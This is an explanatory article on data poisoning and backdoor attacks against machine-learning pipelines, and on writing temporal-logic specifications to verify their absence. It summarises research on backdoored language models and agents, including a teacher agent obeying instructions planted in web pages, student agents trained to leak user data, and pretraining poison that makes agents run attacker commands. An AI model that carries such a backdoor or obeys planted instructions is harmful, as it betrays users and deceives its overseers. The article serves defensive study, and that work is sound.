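# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine-learning pipelines: how to specify and verify their absence

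## What poisoning and backdoors are, and what it means to verify a pipeline

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, removes or alters training records to change what the trained model does. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is a feature of the input, a phrase or a sequence of events that the attacker has picked in advance. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data, or by tampering with the training code or the model's parameters.

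These attacks predate the current generation of AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for network worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. All of these attacks are possible because model builders take much of their data from sources they do not control. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites an industry survey in which organisations feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

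Verifying a pipeline means stating in a precise language what it must always or never do, and then establishing that it complies. Poisoning makes this harder because the training program can have no bugs and work exactly as its developers intended, but on data that an attacker has prepared.

### A training pipeline, stage by stage

Suppose a recycling plant wants a classifier that takes a photograph of an object on the conveyor belt and assigns it to one of four classes: glass, metal, paper or battery. The mistake to fear is a battery in the paper stream, where it can start a fire. (The plant and its figures are invented; the stages are the usual ones.)

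The plant collects 24,000 photographs, some from its own cameras and some from public image collections, and contractors label each one. A cleaning script removes duplicates and blurred pictures, leaving 22,000, and shrinks these to 32 × 32 pixels. An engineer sets aside 2,000 for testing and trains the model on the other 20,000.

The model is a function f whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers θ, its parameters. Training starts from random parameters and repeats one step many times. The program takes a small batch B of labelled photographs (x, y), computes a loss ℓ, which is large when the model's answers are far from the labels, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it:

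θ_new = θ − η · (average over (x, y) in B of the gradient of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) with respect to θ)

Here η is the step size. When the loss stops falling, the engineer tests the model on the 2,000 held-out photographs and, if the score is good enough, installs it at the belt.

A poisoner exploits the fact that every record in a batch enters that average on the same terms, whoever supplied it. Other stages can be attacked too. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, maps each pipeline stage that lacks a digital signature to an attack that could enter there. The plant also might not train its model from scratch. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes training from scratch, fine-tuning a pretrained model that may come from an untrusted source, and outsourcing the whole training job. A customer who outsources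 training can still check the returned model's accuracy, but an untrusted contractor controls everything that produced it.

Training also uses random starting parameters and a random batch order, so two runs on identical data can produce different models. Urban (2024) stresses this non-determinism in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*. Any requirement that compares runs has to account for this randomness.

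### Three aims of poisoning, and a different attack

The crudest aim is to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary, unaltered inputs. An attacker might mislabel thousands of the plant's photographs at random until the sorter is too inaccurate to use. This is called indiscriminate or availability poisoning. It is the easiest kind to notice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, monitoring accuracy and similar metrics usually exposes it, because the damage is large.

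Targeted poisoning aims to make the model fail on a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. An attacker might want the model to classify one brand of battery as paper and handle everything else normally. If that brand appears in 4 of the 2,000 test photographs, getting all four wrong lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and a test set could easily contain no photographs of that brand.

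With a backdoor, the attacker can wait until after training to choose which objects to have misclassified. The attacker adds photographs that carry a trigger, say a small yellow dot, and labels them all "paper". According to Cinà and colleagues, the model typically learns a strong correlation between trigger and label during training, and at test time it assigns inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class. A battery with a yellow dot on it then goes to the paper stream. The trigger can be an edit to an image file or a physical object; Vassilev and colleagues mention sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

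The backdoor attacker thus acts on the training data and again on the input. Goldblum and colleagues base their taxonomy on this, separating attacks on training alone from attacks on both training and testing.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that a finished model gets it wrong. For instance, the attacker might find a faint pattern that makes the plant's sorter label a battery as "paper", without changing any training record. In general-failure and targeted poisoning, the attacker instead changes the training data and leaves the inputs alone. A backdoor is harder to distinguish from an adversarial example because a triggered photograph is also a modified input, but the trigger works because of the poisoned training data. Removing the yellow-dot photographs and retraining should make the dot lose its effect, whereas adversarial examples occur even in models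 that nobody has poisoned. Someone who has only the finished model may be unable to tell the two apart, because a conspicuous patch can sometimes fool a clean model too. The word "planted" in the definition of a backdoor therefore implies a comparison with the model that an untouched pipeline would have produced.

### Terms for describing and measuring an attack

Cinà and colleagues write D for the clean training data, D_p for the records the attacker contributes, and D′ = D ∪ D_p for what the training program receives. The poison set D_p also includes existing records that the attacker has altered. Deleted records are no longer there to list, so a specification can limit deletions only by stating how many it allows.

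The inputs that the attacker later presents to the deployed model are a separate collection, and the terminology for the two is inconsistent. Some authors use "attack dataset" for the records slipped into training, others for the inputs presented afterwards. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) uses "poisoning samples" at training time and "backdoor instances" at test time. From here on, "attack dataset" means the inputs, usually carrying a trigger, that are presented to the deployed model and used to judge the attack's success. "Poison set" means the records slipped into training.

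The poisoning budget is the largest change to the training data that a specification allows the attacker. Its simplest form is a number k of inserted records. With 20,000 training photographs, a budget of 1% is k = 200. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data forced targeted misclassifications. A budget can also limit how much each record may change. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets a specification bound the number of corrupted examples, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the corruption of inputs at test time. *Temporal Robustness against Data poisoning* argues that most threat models focus only on the number of poisoned samples, so an attacker who can easily exceed the expected number may defeat the defence in a short time. It proposes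 using the records' timestamps to measure how early an attack starts and how long it lasts.

Two ratios measure the outcome:

clean accuracy = correct answers on ordinary test inputs ÷ number of ordinary test inputs

attack success rate = attack-dataset inputs that get the attacker's answer ÷ size of the attack dataset

The attack success rate should be measured only on inputs for which the attacker's answer is wrong. If the attacker's target is "paper", a photograph of newspaper that the model labels "paper" is not a successful attack. It also helps to run the same inputs without the trigger, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the trigger caused it. In a backdoor experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics*, where the attacker's chosen class was rare in the dataset, the attack succeeded equally often with and without the trigger. The poison had corrupted the labels, and the trigger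 had no effect.

There is also no agreed level at which an attack counts as successful. *Mithridates* (2023), a method for auditing a pipeline's resistance to backdoors, requires only "non-trivial accuracy" on the backdoor task. That seems right for the recycling plant, where getting one battery in five past the sorter would be enough for an arsonist.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose the plant's model has learned the yellow-dot backdoor. The engineer tests the model on the 2,000 held-out photographs, none of which shows a dot, and it labels 1,960 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 98%, as the plant had hoped. The attacker tests it on 500 photographs of batteries with a yellow dot, and it labels 485 of them "paper", so the attack success rate is 97%.

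These numbers do not conflict, because no photograph counts towards both. *Mithridates* treats the backdoor as a second task with its own inputs and outputs, learned alongside the main one, and a model with enough capacity can do well at both. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) likewise notes that the backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training set and clean, unseen data, so neither training nor validation accuracy reveals the backdoor.

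A few stray triggers in the test set would hardly help reveal the backdoor. The model is right on 98% of ordinary photographs and at most 3% of triggered ones, so each triggered battery lowers the expected number of correct answers by about 0.95. The test set would need about 21 triggered batteries among its 2,000 photographs to lower measured accuracy by one percentage point. An attacker can prevent that by choosing a trigger that is rare in normal use. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 98% accuracy.

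### A run of the pipeline as a trace

A specification states what a pipeline must do in terms of a mathematical object, usually a trace, which is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that one run passes through. A state is a snapshot of whatever the specification mentions. For the plant, it could hold a fingerprint of the dataset, the random seed, the current parameters, the test scores, the approvals given so far and the identity of the model now at the belt. Collection and cleaning each add states, and training adds one for every parameter update if the specification needs that much detail.

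Temporal logic is a language for describing properties of traces. It combines statements that are true or false in a single state, such as "the model is deployed", using operators that describe order in time. We need only four operators below, where p and q stand for any such statements.

| Operator | True at state sᵢ when | Pipeline example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds at sᵢ and at every later state | G (every record in the current batch is on the approved list) |
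| F p (eventually) | p holds at sᵢ or at some later state | F (the backdoor scan is complete) |
| p U q (until) | q holds at sᵢ or at some later state, and p holds at every state from sᵢ up to that point | (not deployed) U (scan passed) |
| p W q (weak until) | p U q holds, or p holds at sᵢ and at every later state | (not deployed) W (scan passed) |

The last two formulas differ only when q never happens. If the engineer abandons a run before the scan, the model never reaches the belt, and the run satisfies the W formula but violates the U formula. In general, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) and F q. W is normally the right operator for a deployment gate, since an abandoned run does no harm.

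A property is a safety property if every violation of it is complete after finitely many steps of a trace, so that nothing later can repair it. The W formula in the table is one. If the model goes live without a passed scan, the violation is complete at that moment, and a monitor watching the run could have blocked the step. "The scan is eventually complete" is not a safety property, because in an open-ended run the scan could still come later, so no finite stretch of the run refutes it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any temporal-logic formula over the finite trace of an agent's plan. The narrower sense is the useful one here because it picks out the requirements that a monitor can enforce before the damage is done.

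The temporal operators in such a formula are easy to handle, but the statements inside them are often hard to check. It takes only one lookup to check that a record is on the approved list. "The deployed model gives the same answer with and without any small sticker" also describes a single state, but it covers more inputs than anyone could try. The requirement that a poison set made no difference is a hyperproperty, because it compares runs rather than describing a single trace.

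*Towards logical specification of adversarial examples in machine learning* addresses a related threat by specifying a property of the modelled system whose violation indicates that threat. Applying the same method to poisoning means finding properties whose violation would reveal a poisoned run.

### Proof and test

A test runs the system on particular cases. If the engineer tries 10,000 different stickers and one makes the system classify batteries as paper, the requirement is false. If none does, the engineer has learned only about those 10,000 stickers. A patch of just 3 × 3 colour pixels can take 256²⁷ forms, roughly 10⁶⁵, and each can be placed at many positions on the photograph. Sampling gives a statistical estimate of how often the model fails, but the estimate holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Urban makes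 a related complaint that the guarantees for machine-learned models in general are probabilistic, which is not enough to ensure an acceptable failure rate under any circumstance.

A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every attack within a stated budget. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and Baader, 2024) computes one for the training process itself. The method tracks a set that contains all the parameters any permitted poisoning could lead to, and uses that set to derive an upper bound on the backdoor success rate. The bound holds for every poison set within the budget, including those nobody has thought of, whereas an experiment with one poison set shows only how well that attack did.

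A verifier is a program that claims to produce proofs. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "not proved" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete, but neither program is useful. Achieving both is difficult. Urban cites classical results of Turing and Rice showing that no algorithm can settle every such question about every program. For narrower problems, a method that is both sound and complete may exist but require too much computation to run.

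Designers of poisoning certificates generally keep soundness and give up completeness. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* presents a sound technique in a tool called Antidote, and *Abstract Gradient Training* describes its own certificate as sound but potentially incomplete. Suppose that 50 inserted photographs could raise the attack success rate at the plant to 10% at worst, but a sound, incomplete verifier calculates an upper bound of 40% because it reasons with a larger set of parameters than the true one. The verifier can prove that the rate stays below 50% but not that it stays below 20%, although both are true. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of an attack or even of a weakness, and the engineer who gets one has to find a tighter method, change the training or fall back on tests.

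A successful proof holds only up to the number of poisoned photographs it assumes. The plant's certificate for k = 50 does not cover a poison set of 51, and no verifier can work out how many photographs an attacker could insert. Estimating that number requires knowing where the photographs came from and who could have tampered with them.

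## How poisoned data and backdoors get into training

Cinà and colleagues describe an attacker by its goal, its knowledge of the target system and its capability to change the data or the training. A specification that a pipeline is "not poisoned" has to state all three before anyone can check it.

The attacker's goal determines which failure the specification should rule out. At the recycling plant, a battery sorted into the metal stream is a nuisance, but one sorted into the paper stream can start a fire. The specification should therefore either name the wrong answer to rule out or cover every wrong answer. Some attackers want to slow the model down instead of making it give wrong answers. Cinà and colleagues mention this kind of attack, called "sponge" poisoning, which a specification limited to labels would not cover.

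An attacker who cannot see the plant's model can still poison it by collecting similar photographs, training a substitute and designing the poison against that. Simple backdoors don't need a substitute. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Xinyun Chen and colleagues showed that an attack could work when the attacker knew nothing about the model or any training records except the attacker's own. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, since nobody can verify that these details have stayed secret.

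That leaves capability, which depends on the part of the pipeline the attacker can reach.

### Routes into the pipeline

Anyone who can publish on the web can plant material in scraped data. Large image datasets often consist of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues pointed out that whoever buys an expired domain listed in such a dataset controls what later users download from it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an overview of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset (roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images) this way at about $60. Carlini's group also considered edits to Wikipedia. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's estimate that an attacker could alter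 up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training corpus.

However, most of a modern training corpus comes from ordinary web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on such a page would end up in the training data. They used saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and posted nothing on live sites. They found that 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of injected comments survived text extraction, and about 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker choosing pages at random would therefore have to try about 190,000 to get 250 documents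 into the corpus.

An attacker who chooses only pages with comment sections, instead of picking pages blindly, removes the first factor. About 6,300 comments would then be enough, provided that the crawler visits those pages and the moderators leave the comments up. Graf and colleagues also examined automated advertisements and found them useless for this purpose because their content does not appear in the scraped text.

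The plant's contractors cannot add photographs, but a dishonest one can mislabel every photograph in his share. Cinà and colleagues call an attack that changes labels but not inputs "label-flip poisoning". They cite work showing that random flips can do far less damage than well-chosen ones. An engineer who tests the plant's training by flipping labels at random will therefore tend to underestimate the threat. They also cite work showing that finding the most damaging flips is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

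After pretraining a language model on the large corpus, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, often supply these conversations. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web. An attacker can also poison preference data. Human raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A malicious rater can prefer the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The reward model then gives harmful answers high scores after the trigger, and the language model learns from those scores. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied this attack in 2023.

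An attacker can poison an agent, a language model that acts by calling tools or operating a browser, without access to its training dataset. Developers often record a large "teacher" agent carrying out tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the teacher would encounter. The teacher followed some of them and leaked user data, the recordings went into the training set, and the student learned to leak data too. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 200 poisoned recordings among about 4,000 led the student to leak data in every triggered task. On web-navigation tasks, 1,242 among about 54,000 gave an attack success rate of 92%.

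The trigger in this experiment was the hidden instruction itself, so the attack might have worked as ordinary prompt injection, with little contribution from training. Boisvert and colleagues tested this by giving the same text to the student before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time on the customer-service tasks and 41% on the web tasks. The poisoned recordings therefore account for most of the effect in the first setting and about half in the second.

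Someone who publishes pretrained weights can poison far more of the training data than someone who slips records into a dataset. Boisvert and colleagues backdoored models by training them on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, which is more than any outsider could insert. They then fine-tuned these models on thousands of clean examples, as an unsuspecting customer would. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on the customer-service benchmark and at 100% on web navigation, even though the clean web data came from the same source as the poisoned data and differed mainly in having no poison.

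The architecture, meaning the code that defines how f computes its answer from an input and the parameters, can also contain a backdoor. Suppose someone adds a fixed branch to the plant's model that outputs zero on ordinary photographs and a large score for "paper" when there is a yellow dot. The branch has no trainable parameters, so retraining from scratch on clean data leaves it in place. Training will not learn to compensate for it either, because the branch outputs zero on every clean photograph and so does not affect the loss. Only someone who reads the model's code, or happens to test it with a yellow dot, will find the backdoor. An attacker who can edit the training program has similar options, including tampering with the random-number generator that sets the batch order.

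### Why training learns the planted behaviour

BadNets, a 2017 attack by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, is the classic example of planting a backdoor by stamping a small patch on training images and relabelling them. Gu and colleagues considered an attacker who is contracted to do all the training. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by adding records to the training set. Adding around 50 images carrying a pattern to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Five images were enough when the attacker only needed the model to misidentify inputs very similar to one particular image.

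A simplified model shows why so few records can suffice. Let t(x) be 1 if photograph x has a yellow dot and 0 if it does not. Suppose that the model's score for "paper" includes a term w·t(x), where w is a parameter that starts at 0. With the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, a photograph labelled "paper" has the gradient

∂ℓ/∂w = −(1 − p) · t(x)

where p is the probability that the model currently assigns to "paper". Photographs without a dot have t(x) = 0 and do not move w at all. A dotted battery labelled "paper" starts with p near 0, so it moves w upwards at almost full strength.

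Each record appears in one batch per pass through the data, so early in training k mislabelled batteries raise w by about ηk/|B| per pass, where η is the step size and |B| the batch size. The increase shrinks once w is large enough for the model to answer "paper". It does not depend on the number of clean photographs, because doubling that number adds batches but none of them lowers w. This independence is only approximate in real networks, which have no parameter reserved for yellow dots, because clean data can gradually disturb the shared parameters that detect them. Clean fine-tuning also tends to leave a backdoor in place, because without triggered examples the loss does not directly penalise it.

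A careful labeller would notice a battery labelled "paper". Correctly labelled poison, usually called clean-label poison, avoids this risk of detection. The attacker contributes photographs of paper, labelled "paper", with changes too slight for a person to see. A dot on an ordinary photograph of paper has little effect, because if the model already gives p = 0.95, the push on w in the formula is only 0.05, a twentieth of what a mislabelled battery contributes. The attacker therefore alters the photographs to make the paper harder for the model to recognise, so the trigger becomes the more useful clue.

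Cinà and colleagues describe feature collision, a targeted attack that needs no trigger. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the network computes for x just before its final classification step. The attacker wants the model to classify the battery photograph x_t as paper. They take a photograph x of paper and look for a small change δ that brings φ(x + δ) close to φ(x_t). To a person, the altered photograph still shows paper. Training on it moves the boundary between classes so that this region of φ-values counts as "paper", and the model then misclassifies the battery. The attack works best when the victim keeps φ fixed and trains only the last step, as people often do when they fine-tune a downloaded model.

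### Choosing the worst poison: a two-level problem

An attacker who wants the most damaging poison set has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, slightly adapted, it reads:

maximise over δ ∈ Δ: L_attack(V, θ*)

subject to: θ* ∈ argmin over θ of L_train(D ∪ D_p^δ, θ)

The lower line describes the victim's training. D is the clean data, D_p^δ is the poison set after the attacker has applied the changes δ, and L_train is the total training loss. The parameters θ* minimize this loss; the symbol ∈ allows for several equally good solutions. The upper line describes the attacker's choice of δ. V is a set of ordinary inputs with correct labels, and L_attack measures how badly the trained model does on them. Δ is the set of all changes the attacker may make, so it encodes the poisoning budget.

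As written, the problem describes general failure. For a backdoor, let A be the attack dataset, in which every input is labelled with the attacker's answer. The attacker minimises L_attack(A, θ*) + λ·L_attack(V, θ*), where λ sets the weight given to clean accuracy. For targeted poisoning, A contains the few chosen inputs, without any trigger.

Solving this directly takes a lot of computation because every candidate δ requires a complete training run. For support vector machines, an older and simpler kind of classifier, Battista Biggio and colleagues used implicit differentiation to calculate, without retraining, how a small change to a poison record shifts θ*. This method is harder to apply to neural networks because their training loss has many minima, and training rarely reaches one exactly.

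Gradient matching, a method by Jonas Geiping and colleagues for correctly labelled, targeted poison, replaces the inner problem with a condition on single training steps. Let g_a be the gradient of the attacker's loss, that is, of the loss on the target battery when its label is "paper". Let g_p be the average gradient of the poison records with their own, correct labels. A training step on the poison changes the parameters by −ηg_p, and to first order this changes the attacker's loss by −η(g_p · g_a). So if the two gradients point in the same direction, every ordinary step on the poison records also teaches the model to call that battery "paper". The attacker therefore picks δ, within Δ, to minimise

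1 − (g_p · g_a) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_a‖)

which is 0 when the directions agree exactly. Nothing in the resulting photographs need look wrong, and nobody has mislabelled them.

Any poison set these methods find gives only a lower bound on the damage possible within Δ, whereas a certificate requires an upper bound.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poison mostly as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough to implant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish and that survives later training. The models in that study had completed only 5% of a full pretraining run. If the share is what matters, larger models are harder to attack, because they train on more data and the attacker has to supply more poison.

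Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

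Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The planted behaviour was again to output gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity (unpredictability) of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

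The researchers tried only three amounts, so these results alone cannot show that the threshold is constant. It could be 110 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. There is further evidence for a constant threshold in how the models learned during training. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

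In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a half-way checkpoint and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed. Putting many of them in the same batch made the attack somewhat less efficient, perhaps because it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

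The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant in much larger models. In its summary, Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. When they continued training Pythia on only clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended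 on how the poison had been distributed.

### Later experiments on the amount of poison

Several groups have since found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the number needed varies a lot. *SilentCall* (2026) is the most systematic of these studies, with 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. It varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success was common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and near the boundary it depended on the random seed.

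Boisvert and colleagues found a much lower threshold when they put poisoned recordings directly into the customer-service training data. Forty recordings had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On web navigation, the smallest number with any effect was 225. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% from 90 samples with a trigger based on input length. The type of trigger also matters. In Boisvert and colleagues' web navigation tests, with 5% of the data poisoned, a natural-looking phrase of 100 tokens reached 98%, while a string of random characters of the same length reached 8%.

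Model size has no consistent effect on how well backdoors work. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several backdoors on models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost perfectly on the smallest models and well on the largest, but its success rate was only 2% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was also among the most susceptible to a backdoor that suppressed refusals.

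Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a pretraining backdoor survives clean post-training, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with a poison share of 0.1%, then turned each into a command-line agent using only clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. An attack succeeded if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. For the largest model, the success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command.

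The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the rule. Documents that stated it in ordinary prose, such as in a technical note, produced the 92.7%, while those that showed an assistant following it in a conversation produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a fact the model has absorbed available.

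These results only partly support the finding of Souly and colleagues. A poison share of 0.1% corresponds here to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced this to 2,500, still ten times the 250 used in the earlier study, the rare-string attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. They did not test such small amounts with the file-path trigger. Because all their models trained on the same quantity of text, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. It does show that 250 documents are not always enough. Implanting a command that must survive several further stages of training can take far more poisoned documents than implanting gibberish output that is measured directly after pretraining.

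The two studies of web poisoning also found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor, without a trigger, and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning. About 40% of the original effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. The studies tested different behaviours and model sizes, so each result could be right for its own case, and a specification should not rely on either trend.

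Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison sets that failed to produce a backdoor on their own but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example in a poison set has both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing indicates that one depends on the other. In the simplified model, if every photograph has a dot and the label "paper", a constant added to the "paper" score receives exactly the same update as w. Only clean photographs of batteries lower the constant again, leaving w to produce the effect. An engineer who tests suspicious records by training on them alone may therefore wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

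When poisoning degrades a model's general performance, the poisoned share of the training data is still a sensible measure of the attack. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a fraction ε of corrupted tokens and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as C·ε^a, where C and a depend on model size and training time. Clean and corrupted data influence the same predictions in this setting, so adding clean data reduces the harm.

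### Documented cases

Most of the evidence on backdoors comes from researchers attacking their own models. The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues list are cruder. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements from them, and Chinese and Korean chatbots did the same. People have also manipulated search engines' auto-complete suggestions. Extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens on wheels with the label "Jewish baby strollers" so that Google's image search would return them for that phrase.

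In all of these cases, the attackers used public inputs that the system learned from, and the results were public. None of the attacks was a backdoor, but that is weak evidence that nobody has planted one, because a backdoor that works as intended has no publicly visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

### From a route to a budget

The attacker's budget should be based on what a route lets the attacker do, and the experiments help to choose its unit. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a limit of 0.001% of the training tokens would permit about 1,550 documents of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, six times as many as they needed. For backdoors, the specification should therefore limit the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the training tokens. The experimental thresholds should not be used as the budget, because a stronger attack might need fewer records.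 The plant should work out how many records an attacker could supply, and then check whether training withstands that many.

The time it would take to notice a takeover can help estimate the attacker's budget. If a public image source delivers 40 photographs a day and the plant would notice a takeover within 10 days, the budget for that source is 400 photographs. If an attacker uses several routes at once, the specification has to allow for the combined budget of those routes. No such number exists for weights and code, since a single edit can do anything. For these, the specification has to assume the attacker has full control, or require evidence that the component came unaltered from someone the plant trusts.

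| Route | What the attacker can do | Budget to state |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped or crowd-sourced data | Insert or replace whole records | Count: at most k records per source, within a stated time window |
| Bulk corruption of scraped data, for general failure | Degrade many records | Fraction: at most a share ε of records or tokens |
| Labels | Change labels, leave inputs alone | Label changes: at most m, for example the size of one contractor's share |
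| Correctly labelled poison | Alter inputs slightly, keep correct labels | Count and size: at most k records, each changed by no more than a stated distance, with no label changes |
| Fine-tuning data | Insert example conversations | Count: at most k examples, however large the clean set is |
| Preference data | Insert or reverse comparisons | Count: at most r comparisons, for example all those by one rater |
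| Data gathered by agents | Plant instructions in pages or tool outputs | Count and time window: all recordings that touched an untrusted source while the attacker could control it |
| Downloaded weights | Set every starting parameter | Full control, unless the weights match a trusted fingerprint |
| Architecture and training code | Change how the model computes or learns | Full control, unless the code matches a reviewed version |

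## Writing a temporal-logic property for one training run

A specification describes what the attacker may do, which is the budget, and what must hold in the pipeline as long as the attacker stays within that budget. For a single run, an engineer can write the second part as temporal-logic formulas over the trace. There seems to be no standard set of such formulas for poisoning and backdoors, so the ones below are examples written for the recycling plant, except those taken from a named work.

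### What the state contains

A formula can mention only what is in the state. At the plant, each state sᵢ holds:

- the phase: collect, clean, train or deploy
- D, the dataset as it stands, and B, the batch in use (empty outside training)
- L, the list of approved records
- θ, the model's current parameters
- x and ŷ, the current input and the model's output, once the model is at the belt
- alarm, which is true in any state where a person or program raises one

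Four more items stay fixed for the whole run: a validation set V of ordinary photographs with correct labels, an accuracy floor c, a family T of triggers, and the attack dataset. The engineer has to write these down before training starts, because if someone could lower c after seeing the accuracy, any run could be made to meet it.

In the following shortened run, an attacker has hidden dotted batteries labelled "paper" among 400 photographs from a public source.

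| State | Phase | What happens | Accuracy on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | collect | The 400 photographs arrive with the rest | – |
| s₁ | clean | A reviewer approves everything except the 400 | – |
| s₂ | train | The first batch contains none of the 400 | 26% |
| s₃ | train | Some of the 400 enter a batch | 93% |
| s₄ | train | The reviewer approves the 400 | 88% |
| s₅ | deploy | The model goes to the belt | 98% |

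### Approval before use

The simplest property keeps every record out of training until someone has approved it:

for every record r: (r ∉ B) W (r ∈ L)

The dataset is finite, so "for every record" is shorthand for one formula per photograph. The run above violates the formula at s₃, and the later approval at s₄ does not undo the violation. The formula expresses a safety property, so a monitor could have blocked the batch.

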